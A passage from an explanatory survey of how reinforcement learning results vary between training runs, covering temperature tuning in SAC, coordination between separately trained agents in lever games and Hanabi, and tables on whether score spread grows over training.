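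Liu's experiment is also weak evidence about agents with similar returns, because one agent averaged 500, the maximum, and the other averaged 131. Four of the eight agents reached the maximum, and comparing those four would be more relevant.

Hussing and colleagues also showed that developers can make behaviour more consistent. A number called the temperature sets the size of SAC's bonus for random actions. In an idealised version of the algorithm, the probability of an action is proportional to

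exp(Q / α)

where Q is the action's estimated value and α is the temperature. Suppose one run values two actions at 10 and 8, while another run values them at 8 and 10. With α = 1, the first run chooses the first action 88% of the time and the second run chooses it 12% of the time. With α = 10, the figures are 55% and 45%.

QED is based on a proof that if the temperature α is at least the largest difference between two runs' estimates divided by a number κ, the KL divergence between their policies is at most 2κ. Another run's estimates aren't available during a single run, so QED uses the disagreement between the run's own two critics instead. It raises the temperature where the critics disagree and lowers it as they converge.

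With well-chosen settings, QED reduced the divergence about a hundredfold without lowering returns. Part of that drop could come from a larger σ, because doubling σ in the formula above divides the divergence by four even if the typical actions stay equally far apart. Hussing and colleagues therefore also measured the distance between the agents' actions during the tasks, and it fell too. On cheetah run, all three QED agents they compared began with the same wide jump.

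Consistent behaviour didn't always bring consistent returns. The confidence interval for the return narrowed by up to half for MAD-SAC, but not for SAC, because some of its runs became unstable. Minimising the divergence also reduced the return, by about 5% for MAD-SAC and more than 10% for SAC.

### When separately trained agents have to cooperate

Cooperative games directly test whether differences in behaviour matter. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. They score 1 point for matching on any of the first nine levers, 0.9 for matching on the tenth, and nothing for choosing different levers.

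An agent that trains with itself learns to choose one of the nine 1-point levers and always scores 1.0. Another run may learn a different lever and also score 1.0. If each run settles on one of the nine at random, agents from two different runs choose the same lever only one time in nine, so their average score together is 0.11. The runs have no variance in return, but agents from most pairs of runs can't work together.

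To avoid such arbitrary choices, Hu, Lerer and colleagues trained agents with partners for whom interchangeable parts of the game had been randomly relabelled. In the lever game, these agents all chose the 0.9 lever, the only one still recognisable after the relabelling.

The problem also arises in Hanabi, a cooperative card game where players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example that agents might invent a convention during training where the hint "blue" means "play your leftmost card", which a partner from another run wouldn't know.

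*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) measured the effect in three-player Hanabi, with ten independent runs per method. When agents trained with the relabelling method played with copies of themselves, their scores barely varied between runs, averaging 23.98 points with an uncertainty of 0.03. In teams that mixed agents from different runs, the average fell by more than a quarter, to 17.36, even though the method was designed to prevent incompatible conventions.

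Mixed-team scores measure how compatible agents are, not how similar. Two agents can differ in many harmless ways, but a single misunderstood hint can ruin a game. The appropriate measure depends on the use. For a robot that works alone, performance under disturbance may matter more than whether it moves like robots from other training runs. For language models, the relevant behaviour may be how a model uses its reasoning. In Mendi and Bent's experiment, a measure of this even changed sign between runs.

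### Whether the spread grows during training

The spread of scores at the end of training doesn't show how that spread developed. Suppose a successful run scores 800 and an unsuccessful one scores 0. The table gives the number of unsuccessful runs out of 100 at four points in training, with the standard deviation of the scores in brackets. All the numbers are invented.

| Pattern | 25% of training | 50% | 75% | End |
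|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late starters catch up | 90 (240) | 60 (392) | 20 (320) | 2 (112) |
| Failures persist | 90 (240) | 30 (367) | 30 (367) | 30 (367) |
| Successful runs collapse late | 90 (240) | 0 (0) | 10 (240) | 30 (367) |

Persistent failures and late collapses produce the same final spread of 367, but the spread from persistent failures had been constant since halfway through training, while the spread from late collapses had grown from zero. More training might help if some runs start learning late, but stopping earlier would be better if runs tend to collapse.

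All three patterns occur in real experiments. In Bjorck and colleagues' walker experiments, only a few of the stalled runs recovered. In Machado and colleagues' DQN runs on Asterix, the spread grew late in training while the mean fell, so at least one run must have got worse. On the hopper-hop task, Hussing and colleagues found that MAD-SAC's returns varied widely during training, but with a strong QED setting all the runs converged to the same performance.

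Tanaka and Mahmood provide the largest set of figures, with 100 runs per task. The table compares each run's average score over all of training with its average over the last 100,000 time steps, or the last 500,000 for the Atari algorithms DQN and Rainbow. Figures are percentages of the score range, averaged over tasks, with the whole-run figure first.

| Algorithm | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Min-max IPR-90 |
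|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 20.6 → 21.1 | 28.9 → 30.5 | 35.1 → 39.2 | 29.3 → 33.4 |
| SAC | 22.2 → 25.9 | 26.4 → 32.1 | 32.6 → 40.7 | 19.9 → 25.3 |
| TD-MPC | 33.7 → 41.6 | 39.8 → 48.6 | 43.2 → 53.0 | 12.0 → 10.5 |
| TD-MPC2 | 32.6 → 38.7 | 40.7 → 50.2 | 44.8 → 54.0 | 18.2 → 17.5 |
| DQN | 11.1 → 8.2 | 23.2 → 20.9 | 28.4 → 31.8 | 17.4 → 23.6 |
| Rainbow | 48.8 → 60.7 | 56.7 → 71.8 | 63.2 → 81.5 | 14.3 → 20.8 |

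The spread is wider near the end for four algorithms and narrower for TD-MPC and TD-MPC2, but this difference depends on the choice of tasks. The IPR-90 figures for the first four algorithms cover only the 21 shared tasks. When each algorithm is measured on all the tasks it could learn, the figure rises from 13.4% to 15.0% for TD-MPC and from 17.7% to 19.9% for TD-MPC2.

The spread can also widen for different reasons. Rainbow's 5th percentile rose by 12 points and its 95th by 18, so its bad runs improved, but less than its good ones. DQN's median was lower near the end than over the whole run. If a run keeps improving, its score near the end is higher than its average, so some DQN runs probably declined. PPO's 5th percentile hardly moved, which would happen if failing runs kept failing, but an average over 48 tasks can't show whether the same runs stayed at the bottom.

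This evidence doesn't show that the spread between runs grows as training continues. A whole-run average includes the early period, when all agents score poorly, and it smooths out temporary dips. It can therefore vary less between runs than the final score does, even if the spread stopped growing early on. No study described here has answered this question by counting late starters, persistent failures and late collapses over many seeds. Tanaka and Mahmood have published the data from their 100 runs per task, so other researchers could do this count.

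Even if the spread does grow, an individual run can become easier to predict, because its score so far is informative. If final scores have a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ with the scores halfway through training, a linear prediction made at that point has a typical error of

σ · √(1 − ρ²)

Suppose the standard deviation between runs doubles from 150 points halfway through training to 300 at the end, and the correlation between halfway and final scores is 0.9. Before training, the typical error in predicting a run's final score is 300 points. Halfway through, using the run's current score reduces that error to about 131 points.
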